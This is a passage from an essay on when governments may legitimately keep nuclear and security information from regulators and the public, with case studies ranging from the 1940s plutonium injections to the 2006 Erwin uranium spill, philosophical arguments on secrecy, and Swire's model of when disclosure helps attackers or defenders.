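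In 1947 the Commission's general manager also set conditions for research on patients, including their consent and some prospect of benefit. Few of the Commission's researchers seem to have received these rules, but its officials used them to decide what to declassify. They could release information about experiments that had met the conditions but kept the rest secret, so the patients who had been treated worst were the least likely to find out.

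The secrecy confused the government too. In 1950 an official denied that such experiments had taken place. Jonathan Moreno, who worked for Clinton's committee, could not tell whether the official was covering them up or had been misinformed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Official denied existence of govt radiation*.

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments thought that some of the secrecy it found had been merited, and it noted that after about 1950 the government very rarely classified the existence of human radiation research. When the story broke in 1993, some people pointed out that medical journals had openly published some of the experiments. In a footnote, the committee allowed that officials may have thought bad publicity would endanger national security, presumably by weakening support for the weapons programme. On that reasoning, however, an agency could classify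 anything that made it look bad.

An adversary would have gained very little from the reports. The Smyth Report had already described plutonium publicly. Data on how the body excretes it might have helped a foreign programme protect its own workers, but the Commission's officials did not give this as their reason for secrecy. A full report on the injections, finished in 1950, was not available to the public until 1971, even though safety procedures for people who handled plutonium had come to be based on its data.

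### The B-29 accident report in *United States v. Reynolds*

On 6 October 1948 a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire in the air and crashed at Waycross, Georgia. Nine of the thirteen people on board died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

The Air Force refused to release the report. Its secretary, Thomas Finletter, told the court that the aircraft had been on a secret mission with confidential equipment, and its senior lawyer swore that disclosure would seriously hamper national security. The Air Force offered to let the widows question the three surviving crew members about anything unclassified. The trial judge then ordered the government to show him the report so that he could check the claim. When it refused, he treated negligence as proven and found for the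 widows. The Supreme Court reversed that judgment in 1953 without reading the report, and its decision established the modern state secrets privilege. The widows settled for 75% of the original award.

The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s. In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, whose father had died in the crash, found it through the internet. It described a fire in one engine and said that the Air Force had not fitted heat shields required by its own technical orders. It also found that nobody had properly briefed the civilians on how to escape. Fisher's *The state secrets privilege is too easy to abuse* points out that the report does not discuss the secret equipment. *Original 'state secrets' case papers not 'fraud on court'* (2005), from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, also says that the papers contain no military secrets.

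The families went back to court, arguing that the Air Force had won by fraud, and lost. In *Herring v. United States* (2005), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held that reopening a judgment this old required clear proof of deliberate fraud on the court. Because the Air Force had made its statements under oath, the families first had to show that they could not reasonably be read as true. Finletter had objected to revealing the mission or "information concerning its operation or performance". The judges read "its" as referring to the aircraft, and noted that the widows' own lawyers had read it the same way in the 1950s. On that reading, the claim covered the workings of the B-29, which the report did describe.

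The court also listed details in the report that might have been sensitive in 1948, including the name of the electronics squadron and the mission's need for a bomber able to fly at 20,000 feet or more. It said judges half a century later could hardly know which small facts would have interested a Soviet spy.

The Third Circuit found only that the Air Force's claim could be read as true, which is much easier to establish than that releasing the report would have done harm. Release might not have done harm, because Soviet engineers already knew the aircraft well. They had taken apart one of several B-29s that landed in the Soviet Far East in 1944 and 1945 and built a copy, the Tu-4. A list of American maintenance failures might still have interested them, because the B-29 carried atomic bombs. But the widows needed only the findings about the heat shields and the briefing, and the Air Force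 could have blacked out most of the rest, including the squadron's name and the altitude.

### The Mayak explosion

On 29 September 1957 a tank of liquid radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a plant in the southern Urals that made plutonium for Soviet weapons. The tank's cooling had failed, and the waste dried out and overheated. There were no immediate casualties, according to a report for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. But Rabl (2012), in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957*, says the explosion contaminated 20,000 square kilometres where 270,000 people lived. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident* gives only about 400 square miles (1,000 square kilometres), a figure that probably leaves out the more lightly contaminated land.

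After the Kyshtym explosion, a regional newspaper described the strange glow in the sky as the northern lights. Over the next two years, the authorities moved about 10,000 people out of their homes without telling them exactly why, according to Sky History's *Kyshtym disaster*. The Soviet government first admitted the explosion in June 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster.

Soviet officials had a military secret to protect, since any public account of the contamination would have drawn attention to the plutonium plant. But the secrecy seriously harmed the villagers, and American intelligence already knew roughly where the plant was. A warning about local milk and water would not have revealed how much plutonium the plant made.

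The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) also kept quiet, although it was receiving reports of an accident by 1958. The Black Vault, a website that publishes released government documents, describes one from that May, based on talk among Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels world's fair. More reports followed in 1959 and 1961. The American public heard little about the accident until 1976, when Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, described it in print. In November 1977 an American nuclear safety campaign group obtained some of the CIA's reports under FOIA. The group accused the agency of hiding the disaster for nearly twenty years, according to NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*.

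American overseers had not been informed either. In January 1978 the Department of Energy told Representative Morris Udall, who chaired a House committee, that it had known about the accident for some time before the reports became public. That May, Peter Bradford, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), asked his staff what had happened. Their unclassified answer, reproduced in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*, relied on two short documents from the energy agencies and the same CIA reports that the campaigners had obtained. Bradford could therefore learn little more from unclassified material than a private citizen could through a FOIA request.

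Later in 1978 a panel of CIA advisers suggested that the agency publish an unclassified account to correct exaggerated stories in the press. The agency's scientific intelligence office advised against it. In *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), a memorandum to the CIA's director, the office noted that Americans were having an "intense debate" about nuclear power and radioactive waste, and warned that the agency could get caught in the middle. The office also dismissed a massive explosion of stored waste as "scientifically incredible", although that is what had happened.

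Rabl argues that the CIA knew clearly what had happened by 1960, and kept quiet to protect the young nuclear industry and to avoid questions about Hanford, the American plutonium works. The documents support only the weaker claim that the agency knew there had been a serious accident, but not what had caused it. An official who reviewed the earlier reports in 1977 called them vague and rumour-like, and in 1978 both the CIA and the Department of Energy were still wrong about the cause. The 1978 memorandum shows that CIA officials were worried about a domestic debate by then, but it cannot show why they kept quiet in 1958, when they had informants and secret flights over the Urals to protect.

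Moscow already knew about the explosion, so an American announcement could have given it new information only about how the CIA had found out. That was a good reason to protect the sources, but a weaker one for keeping the accident from engineers at Hanford, who also stored liquid waste in tanks. In its letter to Udall, the Department of Energy said that it could not conceive of a credible accident caused by exploding waste. Specialists might have questioned that claim if they had seen the reports earlier.

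### The Windscale fire

Less than two weeks after the Mayak explosion, a reactor caught fire at Windscale, a site on the coast of north-west England that made plutonium for British bombs. The fire spread radioactive iodine over the surrounding farmland, and the authorities banned the sale of milk from an area of about 200 square miles. Unlike the people near Mayak, residents knew within days that there had been an accident.

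The Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the reactor, asked Sir William Penney to investigate. Penney led the design of Britain's nuclear weapons and was a member of the Authority, but he criticised the way it was organised. He also found that the instruments were unsuitable for the procedure that had started the fire and that the operators had no proper manual for it. His report was ready on 26 October 1957.

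Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, had just returned from Washington, where President Eisenhower had promised to ask Congress to relax the law that stopped the United States from sharing nuclear weapons information, a change Britain had wanted since 1946. Macmillan wrote in his diary that Penney's report was scrupulously honest, but that publishing it to the world, and especially to the Americans, might endanger Congress's agreement. He also worried about public confidence in the Authority. On 8 November the government published a White Paper, a shorter official account, and withheld the full report until January 1988, when the normal thirty-year limit expired.

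This case also involved military secrets. Besides plutonium, the Windscale reactor was producing tritium for hydrogen bombs and polonium for bomb triggers, and details of that work might have helped a Soviet analyst judge how far the British programme had got. Penney's criticism of the instruments and the missing manual was of no obvious use to the Soviet Union, but it could have been very useful to members of the US Congress, who were about to decide whether Britain could be trusted with American designs. Macmillan was withholding the report partly to keep it from them.

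Macmillan's decision not to publish Penney's report can reasonably be defended. The White Paper admitted that the instruments had been inadequate, that staff had made errors of judgement and that the organisation was weak, so the public had the main conclusions. The government also commissioned and published further reviews of the Authority's organisation and safety. Congress changed the law in the summer of 1958, and the agreement that followed has been central to British defence ever since. No one can know whether publishing the report would have prevented the agreement. But if Macmillan was right to fear that it would, he obtained the agreement by withholding evidence that Congress would have considered important.

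The secrecy may have harmed people living nearby too. The fire also released polonium, which official estimates of the resulting deaths left out until 1983.

### How the secrecy spread

In most of these cases an official had a sound reason to protect part of a file and then withheld all or most of it. The Air Force had secret electronics on the aircraft, but the report it withheld did not discuss them. Macmillan could have removed the material on military production from Penney's report and published the rest. But withholding a whole file was quicker and safer for the official than separating it into parts.

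The experiments are different because Atomic Energy Commission officials recorded no security reason for keeping the reports secret. They could still withhold them because a secrecy system built to protect nuclear weapons already covered the laboratories, and nobody outside that system could see which files it protected.

The officials who decided on secrecy often belonged to the organisation whose conduct was in question. The Air Force had failed to fit the heat shields, and it told the court that the report was too dangerous to release. This does not prove bad faith. The organisation that has had an accident usually knows the most about the technology and what an enemy could do with it. The government can therefore hardly exclude it from the decision, but letting it decide alone is dangerous.

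People inside the system proposed partial disclosure in several of these cases. Friedell wanted to declassify the report on two of the patients, and the CIA's advisers wanted an unclassified account of the Soviet accident. The trial judge in *Reynolds* asked only to read the accident report in private, which would have revealed nothing to the Soviet Union. Their superiors or opponents could refuse because no outsider had both the access to judge the secrecy claim and the power to overrule it. The War Department, however, gave way to Engel, who could threaten an investigation while the department was asking Congress for money.

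The government has since given outsiders a role in at least one of these decisions, the approval of secret experiments on people. President Clinton's 1997 memorandum on classified human research required review boards to include someone from outside the government and allowed any member to appeal a board's approval. It also prohibited researchers from waiving informed consent in classified work.

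## When secrecy from regulators and the public is legitimate

Almost everyone who has written about state secrecy accepts that a government may keep its troop movements secret in wartime, and that it may not hide whatever it likes. They disagree about which other secrets are acceptable and who should decide.

### Could officials defend the secret in public?

Immanuel Kant argued in an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. If someone has to hide a principle because everyone would resist it once they knew, Kant thought the resistance could only come from the principle's injustice.

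The test applies to the principle, not to each action. A general can announce that he hides troop movements from the enemy and still hide them. Colonel Haywood could hardly have announced in 1947 that the Atomic Energy Commission would mark as Secret any reports on human experiments that might lead to lawsuits, because the patients would then have consulted lawyers.

Kant knew that passing the test does not make a policy just, since a ruler strong enough to ignore resistance can be open about an unjust policy. The test is also uninformative unless officials state their principle in enough detail for people to recognise the cases it covers. Haywood's superiors, for example, could have said "We withhold information that would damage national security", which passes easily.

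Jeremy Bentham started from distrust of officials. He argued in "Of Publicity", a chapter of an essay on parliamentary procedure written around 1791, that legislatures should publish their proceedings. He thought this would make members do their duty, let voters make informed choices, and let outsiders contribute what they knew. He answered the objection that the public is too ignorant to judge by saying that people will judge their rulers anyway, and that rulers who keep people ignorant can hardly use that ignorance as an excuse.

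Bentham allowed exceptions to publicity where it would help an enemy, hurt innocent people unnecessarily, or punish guilty people too severely. He did not make an exception for information that would embarrass the government. The first exception depends on what effect publication would have, so anyone with access to the facts can check an official's claim that it applies. Bentham did not explain who should have that access.

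In *Secrets* (1982), the philosopher Sissela Bok presumed that individuals may keep personal matters to themselves, because people need some control over what others know about them. She did not extend this presumption to governments, because they combine secrecy with power over others, and she expected officials to justify what they hide. Like Ashley Deeks, she thought secrecy damages the judgement of the people who practise it. She accepted military secrecy as part of self-defence but warned that officials stretch it to cover much else.

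Bruno (2017), in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, argues that official secrets do not always compromise democratic principle. He thinks citizens can demand openness in some matters and allow their government to act in secret in others. Bok could agree with much of this, but she places the burden of proof on officials who want secrecy. This difference matters most when the evidence of harm is unclear, because officials would then have to disclose.

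### Can citizens consent to secrets they cannot see?

An official can apply Kant's test without consulting anyone, and may overestimate what the public would accept. In *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999) considered policies that a democracy might want but that would fail if they were public, so citizens cannot examine them without ruining them. He proposed that officials could keep such a policy secret as long as the decision to keep it secret was itself open to actual public debate.

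Consent of this kind resembles that of a patient in a blinded drug trial. She does not know which drug she is taking, but she knows that the doctors are withholding this and will tell her when the trial ends, and she has accepted their reasons. Citizens can likewise accept that their government hides bomb designs or the names of informants. Their consent is weak, since most voters have never thought about the Atomic Energy Act. But they can read the act and elect people who would change it, so they consent to it about as much as they do to most laws.

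The comparison to a clinical trial fails if nobody tells the patient that she is in one. In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the legal scholar David Pozen calls this kind of secret deep, meaning that a small group of similar officials conceals even the fact that it is concealing something. A secret is shallow when the public understands that the government is withholding a particular item. Most secrets fall between the two, and Pozen places them by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they find out.

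The purpose of the Manhattan Project was a deep secret, because most members of Congress did not know that it was building an atomic bomb. Almost nobody could therefore argue in 1944 about whether Congress should fund one. The Penney report on the Windscale fire was a shallow secret. Everyone knew that the reactor had burned and that the government had published only a shorter account, so people could argue in 1957 about whether Macmillan should release the report.

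Pozen accepts that national security may sometimes require deep secrets, although he thinks they conflict with democratic values. According to Unredacted's *What is Deep Secrecy* (2010), he wants the government to disclose secret activities in general terms and let other agencies and branches of government check them where possible. The post, from a blog about freedom of information, expresses concern about how much the government could still conceal under this approach.

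Knowing that a secret exists is often not enough. The legal scholar Jenny-Brooke Condon points out that shallow secrets can also conceal illegal government conduct. The widows in *Reynolds* knew there was an accident report, so they at least knew what to ask for. A judge sided with them, but their families did not read the report until about half a century after the crash.

### Is an elected government's authority enough?

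Defenders of executive secrecy can reply that voters elect a government to decide matters they cannot follow closely, including what to keep secret, and can replace it if it does badly. A president who has seen the intelligence can judge better than a newspaper editor what an enemy could do with a document. On this view, demanding public approval for each kind of secret takes back part of the authority that voters gave the government.

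Authority usually binds people whether or not they agree with a particular decision. For example, a driver must obey a valid speed limit even if she thinks it is foolish. Philosophers call this content-independence, and *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* uses it to examine whether secret exercises of power can count as democratic authority. It does not seem absurd that citizens can also be bound by valid decisions they have not heard about, such as an order to move warships. But this argument applies only if the government is acting within its authority, and citizens cannot tell whether it is if the decision stays hidden.

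Elections are also a weaker check on secret decisions than on public ones. In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, the political theorist Rahul Sagar notes that even if elections are seen simply as a contest of skill, voters and rival candidates need information to judge the incumbent. A government that controls this information can hide failures that would have led voters to remove it. The argument from authority is therefore stronger for a secret that will come out before the next election than for one that lasts thirty years, though a new government can open its predecessor's files.

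In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), Sagar argues that judges and legislators struggle to check the executive's secrets because they depend on the executive for the evidence. A judge rarely has the knowledge to contradict an intelligence chief who predicts that disclosure will lead to deaths. Legislators see what agencies choose to show them, and even if they get the full story, they must keep it secret, so citizens cannot tell whether they are overseeing the agencies well. Sagar therefore takes leaks seriously as a remedy, despite their dangers.

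Sagar's objection is strongest for intelligence work, where one agency may hold all the evidence. It is weaker for a reactor or a fuel plant, where a regulator can post its own inspector and take its own measurements. An overseer with incomplete evidence can still sometimes catch an overbroad secrecy claim. In *Reynolds*, for example, the judge could have checked whether the accident report discussed the B-29's electronics without understanding how they worked.

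### Why secret rules are worse than secret facts

The government can hide where its guards stand and still publish the rule that guard positions are secret. Anyone can then debate the rule, and a court can check whether officials follow it. Neither is possible if the rule is secret too. One secret rule can also affect thousands of decisions, so a bad one does wider damage than wrongly hiding a single fact.

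The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought publication was part of what makes a system of rules a legal system. *The Many Faces of Secrecy* quotes his concession that Parliament or Congress might, as a "grim necessity", have to keep secret the details of a law funding research into a new weapon. Such a spending law mostly tells officials what they may buy. Secrecy is much harder to defend when a law tells private citizens what they must do or takes away a right they had.

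Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, proposes a statute to limit secret law and a rule for courts to apply until Congress passes it. Under this kind of clear statement rule, judges would find that Congress had authorised secret law only if Congress had said so plainly. Congress could still allow secret law, but would have to debate it first. This is close to what Thompson wanted, with the addition that courts would enforce it.

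Officials may still need to hide some criteria, such as those customs officers use to choose which parcels to open. But they can show these criteria to an overseer and publish the law that permits the searches, the limits on them and how to complain.

### The Tshwane Principles

The most detailed attempt to turn these arguments into a working standard is the Open Society Justice Initiative's *The Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), known as the Tshwane Principles after the South African municipality where the drafters finished them. According to the document, twenty-two civil society groups and academic centres wrote the principles over two years and consulted more than 500 experts from over 70 countries. The Initiative, a legal organisation funded by the philanthropist George Soros, coordinated the drafting. Its *Understanding the Tshwane Principles*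 explains that an earlier set, written in Johannesburg in 1995, was too broad to guide the details of law reform.

Under the Tshwane Principles, a government may withhold information only if disclosure would pose a real and identifiable risk of significant harm to a legitimate national security interest. That risk must outweigh the public interest in disclosure, and the government must use the least restrictive means of avoiding it. The Principles allow secrecy about matters such as current defence plans, weapons capabilities and the protection of critical infrastructure. When public health or safety is threatened, however, they call for the public to be given any information that would help people understand the threat or protect themselves. They also call for oversight bodies and courts to have access to everything relevant to their work, whatever its classification.

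The Principles do not bind governments, although the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe endorsed them in October 2013. Many of the groups that drafted them campaign for openness, which may explain why the Principles put the burden of proof on the state. The groups also consulted officials and people from the security sector, and they accepted that some secrecy is legitimate. Ian Seiderman of the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation that took part, said in *New global principles on the right to information launched* that governments may appropriately protect some information, but that restrictions "must be strictly necessary".

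### Five conditions for a legitimate secret

These writers disagree about a good deal, but they come close to agreeing on five conditions:

- Officials can identify a harm that an adversary could do with the information.
- Withholding less would not prevent the harm.
- Someone other than the official with an interest in the answer decides, or can overrule the decision.
- The public knows that the secret exists, or at least that the government keeps secrets of that kind.
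- The secrecy has an end date.

The condition about harm rules out secrecy that only protects an official's reputation, which President Obama's classification order already forbids. The condition is harder to apply when officials say that harmless facts would be dangerous in combination. They can be right, but the same argument could be made about almost any fact. Officials who use it ought to be able to tell an overseer what the other facts are and what an adversary could do with all of them together.

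Sagar would doubt that an independent judge can know enough to decide well. I think this is a reason to give the judge technical staff and direct access to the site, rather than leave the decision to an official who may know more but has a stake in the outcome and more to hide.

Governments will sometimes have to break the fourth condition, for example to protect a programme for reading a hostile state's messages. They can still make the general practice public, as democracies do when they pass laws authorising interception, and they can tell overseers about the particular case. If no law refers to the activity, even indirectly, and no overseer knows of it, nobody has consented to it in Thompson's sense.

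A bomb design could be as dangerous in fifty years as it is now, so a fixed end date for its secrecy is unsuitable. A fixed review date would be enough, provided that the reviewer can release the information. Restricted Data has no fixed date for either release or review.

### Why keeping it from a regulator needs a further reason

A confidential briefing is much less likely than publication to reach an adversary. Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a flaw would let an adversary do 100 units of harm, while a public warning would prevent 30. The government should not publish. But if a confidential report to the regulator has a 2% chance of reaching the adversary, its expected harm is only 2 units, and the report is worth making if the regulator could prevent more harm than that. Regulators can often prevent a lot of harm because they can order a repair or shut a plant.

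To justify keeping information from a regulator, an official needs to show, for example, that the regulator's office is insecure or that the information is irrelevant to the regulator's job. If the office is insecure, perhaps because a foreign service has recruited someone there, the official could still brief one trusted inspector, and the government should fix the leak. A nuclear safety inspector who checks submarine fuel does not need to know where the submarines will patrol.

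Secrecy is harder to judge when the regulator would reveal the information by acting on it, as in the earlier example of an intelligence agency that wants to exploit a flaw in reactor controls. The agency may have a good argument for secrecy, but it should not make the decision. Someone responsible for both intelligence and public safety, probably a minister or the president, should decide whether to leave people exposed to the flaw, and for how long. Legislators on the relevant committee should know about the decision, because the regulator cannot object to something it has not heard of.

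### The uranium spill at Erwin

Nuclear Fuel Services, a private company in Erwin, Tennessee, makes fuel for the US Navy's reactors. In 2006 it was also diluting surplus weapons uranium for civilian power stations. It was handling highly enriched uranium, which can be used in bombs because it contains a large share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

On 6 March 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at the plant. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2006* (2007), workers had opened and drained some filters to move an unused glovebox, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves, and had not closed the system tightly afterwards. When staff next sent solution through the line, it ran into the glovebox and out through drains onto the floor. A supervisor noticed yellow liquid coming from under a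 door into a hallway, the Associated Press reported in CBS News' *Tenn. Nuke Accident Hidden From Public*. Workers had seen yellow liquid in the glovebox before, but supervisors had assumed it was natural uranium left over from testing.

The danger was criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction that gives off an intense burst of radiation. It can start if enough enriched solution collects in a compact shape, such as that of the glovebox or an elevator pit in the floor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded that, in different circumstances, the full volume of the transfer would have been more than enough for criticality in either place, and that at least one worker would then probably have suffered acute health effects or died. No chain reaction started, and the spill hurt nobody, according to World Nuclear News' *Military event revealed after over a year*.

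The company failed to tell the NRC within an hour of recognising such an event, as it was required to do. The NRC acted fairly quickly once it knew. By 18 March it had confirmed the shutdown of the process in a letter, and it sent a special inspection team. Dale Klein, the NRC's chairman, told Congress in August 2007 that the agency had given the team's report to Tennessee's radiation office and that its resident inspector had spoken to the mayor of Erwin in the weeks after the spill.

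The residents were told much less. In a May 2006 notice about the plant's uranium inventory, the *Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact*, the NRC reported that part of the plant was in "safe-shutdown mode" and that operations had stopped without the usual clean-out. A careful reader could have worked out that something had gone wrong, but the notice did not mention a spill.

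### The policy behind the silence

In May 2004 the Office of Naval Reactors, the part of the Department of Energy that develops reactors for the Navy, sent the NRC a classified letter. The office was worried about how much the NRC had made public about the Erwin plant and a similar one in Lynchburg, Virginia. That August the NRC adopted a policy of marking nearly all its correspondence about the plants' naval work "Official Use Only". It also removed 1,740 documents from its public archive.

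Naval Reactors had a serious concern because the two plants were authorised to hold a combined 50 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for thousands of weapons, according to *GAO Report* by POGO, a group that campaigned for tighter security there. An internal NRC plan, sent to staff with Pierson's *Update of Communication Plan for Withholding Information from the Public* (2005), warned that facts that seemed innocuous alone could help a terrorist when combined. Klein told Congress that Naval Reactors had supplied specific examples.

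But the policy covered documents by type, regardless of content. Pierson's plan did make an exception for the project that diluted weapons uranium for power stations. Documents from that project were supposed to be reviewed individually. The spill happened in the project's building, and it is not clear why the exception made so little difference. Klein defended the withholding because the records described how the plant handled highly enriched uranium inside its high-security area, and an NRC spokesman said that the naval and commercial work might be hard to separate.

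The NRC also withheld the policy itself. Klein gave several reasons, including that the document referred to a classified letter and listed the collections from which staff would remove information. These are reasons to black out some paragraphs, but they do not explain why the NRC kept residents from reading that it had stopped publishing most documents about the plant next door. Pierson's plan let staff tell callers that "certain information" was no longer available, so the withholding was not a completely deep secret. The spill was much closer to one, since residents had no reason to ask about it.

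The public first learned of the spill from the NRC's annual report to Congress in April 2007, more than thirteen months after it happened. The commissioners had to hold a special vote to name the plant in the report. Congress learned of the spill from the same report, according to Barton (2007), a letter from two senior Republicans on the House energy committee. The two Republicans agreed that the NRC should withhold sensitive security information but objected that it had withheld many documents of no security significance. The committee's Democratic leaders made the same criticism. I see no good reason for leaving Congress out, since its cleared staff could read even the classified letter from Naval Reactors that July.

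### Four decisions about one spill

The five conditions lead to different conclusions for different parts of the Erwin file. The NRC needed the whole file to decide whether the plant could safely restart.

Drawings of the plant's process lines, alarms and guard posts would help a thief or saboteur and be of little use to residents. The NRC was right to withhold them while the plant used the same layout. It could still describe the glovebox and the elevator pit in general terms, and it eventually did, after the company had removed the glovebox and filled the pit with concrete, so the description no longer revealed a weakness.

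Details of how much uranium is in each room of the plant, and when it moves, would help a thief. They should stay secret from the public, but the secrecy should be reviewed regularly and inspectors should check the exact amounts. The total the plant is allowed to hold should be public, because residents can use it to judge how serious an accident or theft could be, and it would not help a thief find the uranium. The NRC could also safely publish the volume of the leak, 35 litres, because it withheld the concentration, which readers would have needed to work out how much uranium had leaked.

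The NRC should have announced the spill within days, once the company had secured the material. An adversary already knew that the plant handled enriched uranium and would have gained very little from learning that some had leaked. Residents and workers could have used the news to question the company and the regulator. Edward McGaffigan, one of the commissioners, said at a closed meeting in May 2007 that he did not want to publish anything that would help a terrorist, but he called that "entirely separate" from an event that could have killed a worker.

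In February 2007 the NRC ordered the company to bring in outside experts to assess its safety culture and to improve how it tracked changes to equipment. The order settled several apparent violations without a fine. It also gave anyone adversely affected 20 days to ask for a hearing, but the NRC marked the order "Official Use Only", so the deadline passed before those people could know the order existed. In practice, this secret rule took away their right to ask for a hearing. Klein admitted that the NRC had not explicitly considered hearing rights when it adopted the 2004 policy. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce counted 45 licence amendments that the NRC had also kept from the public.

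Some of the order concerned security. It listed a failure during a mock attack on the plant two days after the spill, and two guards' failure to search a vehicle. If those weaknesses still existed in February, the NRC might have had good reason to black out those items, but it had no such reason to hide the safety violations or the right to a hearing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Notice of Publication of Confirmatory Order and Opportunity for Hearing* (2007) released the whole order that July, on the ground that the order did not identify current security issues, and gave people another 20 days to request a hearing. Six requests followed.

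On 31 August 2007 the commissioners overturned the 2004 policy. About 1,900 documents written since the start of 2004 were not public, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC to Release Documents Regarding Nuclear Fuel Services and BWX Technologies* (2007). Staff were to black out the sensitive parts of a selection of these, including inspection reports and enforcement actions, and release the rest of the text. They expected this to take until May 2008 and were to treat future documents the same way. The NRC could therefore have withheld less from the start, although reviewing each document took far more work than withholding them all.

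The NRC still withholds some information about the plant from its neighbours. According to the WISE Uranium Project, a campaign group's website, the NRC reported in 2024 that an inspection had found a violation of the least serious grade, but did not publish what the violation was. Residents who want to know more can at least identify the inspection by its date when they ask about it.

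## Estimating whether disclosure helps attackers more than defenders

The judgements about the Erwin file rested on guesses about who would gain from each fact. Many other decisions are harder to call, and security researchers have looked for ways to make such guesses less arbitrary. One of the oldest comes from cryptography.

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows exactly how it works, as long as the enemy does not have the key. This is now called Kerckhoffs's principle. Many soldiers have to use the same cipher, so the enemy will eventually capture a machine or a manual. An army may need years to replace the design, but it can change the key in minutes.

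Computer experts often shorten Kerckhoffs's rule to "no security through obscurity", but the rule lets designers hide a design as long as they don't depend on it staying secret. The US National Security Agency (NSA), for example, keeps some of its cipher designs secret. The rule is less useful outside cryptography, because many dangerous secrets, such as how to compress a bomb's core, can't be replaced like a key once an adversary learns them.

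### Swire's two effects

Soldiers have their own slogan, "loose lips sink ships", which gives the opposite advice. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton White House, asked how both slogans could be right. He considered separately how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Each effect can be low or high, which gives four cases.

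| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

A street map is an example of the public domain case, and hiding it would achieve nothing. In the open source case, outsiders can read a program's code to find and fix its flaws, while attackers learn little that they could not have found by probing the program. The date of a troop landing belongs to the military case, since it would help the enemy and few others outside the army could do anything useful with it. Information sharing is the difficult case because disclosure would greatly help both attackers and defenders. The usual answer is to give the information to selected defenders.

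To decide which case a secret falls into, Swire considered how well a hidden defence works against a first attack, how many attacks there will be, how much attackers learn from each one, whether they share what they learn, and how easily defenders can change the defence between attacks. A concealed alarm at a weapons depot may face one burglar in ten years, and he will probably be imprisoned before he can tell anyone about it. A website's login page may face thousands of automated attempts in a day, from attackers who risk almost nothing by failing and can share what works. Hiding the design therefore protects the depot much longer than the website.

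*Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004), an otherwise admiring review, pointed out that these rankings of high and low have no numbers attached. Dave Aitel, who ran the security company Immunity, objected to Swire's claim that computer security and physical security do not necessarily differ. He argued that people notice when someone steals a chair but may not notice when someone breaks into their computer. Swire could reply that nothing goes missing when a burglar photographs a document either. But Aitel's point still affects the estimate, because defenders who cannot see attacks may wrongly assume that nobody has found an unpublished flaw.

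The people who make the estimate may have other reasons to stay silent. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) argues that an organisation's incentives depend on two largely independent questions, whether disclosure helps security and whether it helps the organisation compete. A company could therefore hide a flaw from customers who would be safer if they knew about it.

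### Fields in which correction is slow

Disclosure often works well for software because the software's maker can write one fix and send it to millions of machines, but locks can't be fixed that way. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way for someone with an ordinary key to one office to make a master key for the whole building. Landlords could stop this only by replacing locks, and many locksmiths were furious.

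Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against copying the rules for disclosing software vulnerabilities. They argued that the balance depends on factors such as whether an adequate defence exists and whether attackers would discover the same thing independently. Publishing a better method for imitating voices, for example, may help people build detectors, but no patch can protect everyone who might be fooled by a phone call. Defending against biological threats is harder still, since even a fast vaccine takes months to develop and distribute.

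Political scientists Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel considered the same balance for terrorism in "Is This Paper Dangerous?" (2010). Information about a weakness can show terrorists where to strike, but secrecy also keeps that information from officials and companies who could fix the weakness. The question had come up in 2005, when a US health official asked the National Academy of Sciences not to publish a paper by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu that modelled how an attacker might poison the milk supply. Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, published it anyway, arguing that the sensitive facts were already easy to find and that the analysis would help people protect the supply.

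Software patches can also come too late. In October 2026 the makers of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites, issued emergency patches for two critical flaws. Attempts to exploit the flaws then surged, and some organisations took their sites offline, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*. Two security firms had found the flaws independently, one using an OpenAI model, so attackers might well have found them too.

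### A simple formula

Officials can put these considerations into one comparison. Publication is worthwhile if

*B* > (1 − *k*) × *a* × *H*

where *B* is the expected loss that people avoid because publication leads them to correct the problem, *a* is the added probability of an attack if an adversary learns the information, *H* is the harm the attack would do, and *k* is the probability that the adversary already knows.

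Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials know of a flaw in a controller that many waterworks use. Publishing the flaw would prompt repairs that avoid $4 million in expected losses. If an adversary did not already know about the flaw, publishing would also raise the chance of a successful attack by 5 percentage points, and such an attack would do $200 million of harm. If there is a 40% chance that the adversary already knows, the expected cost of publishing is 0.6 × 0.05 × $200 million, or $6 million. This exceeds the $4 million benefit, so officials should withhold the flaw for now and warn the waterworks privately. If the chance is 70%, the expected cost falls to $3 million and they should publish. The expected cost equals the benefit when the chance is 60%.

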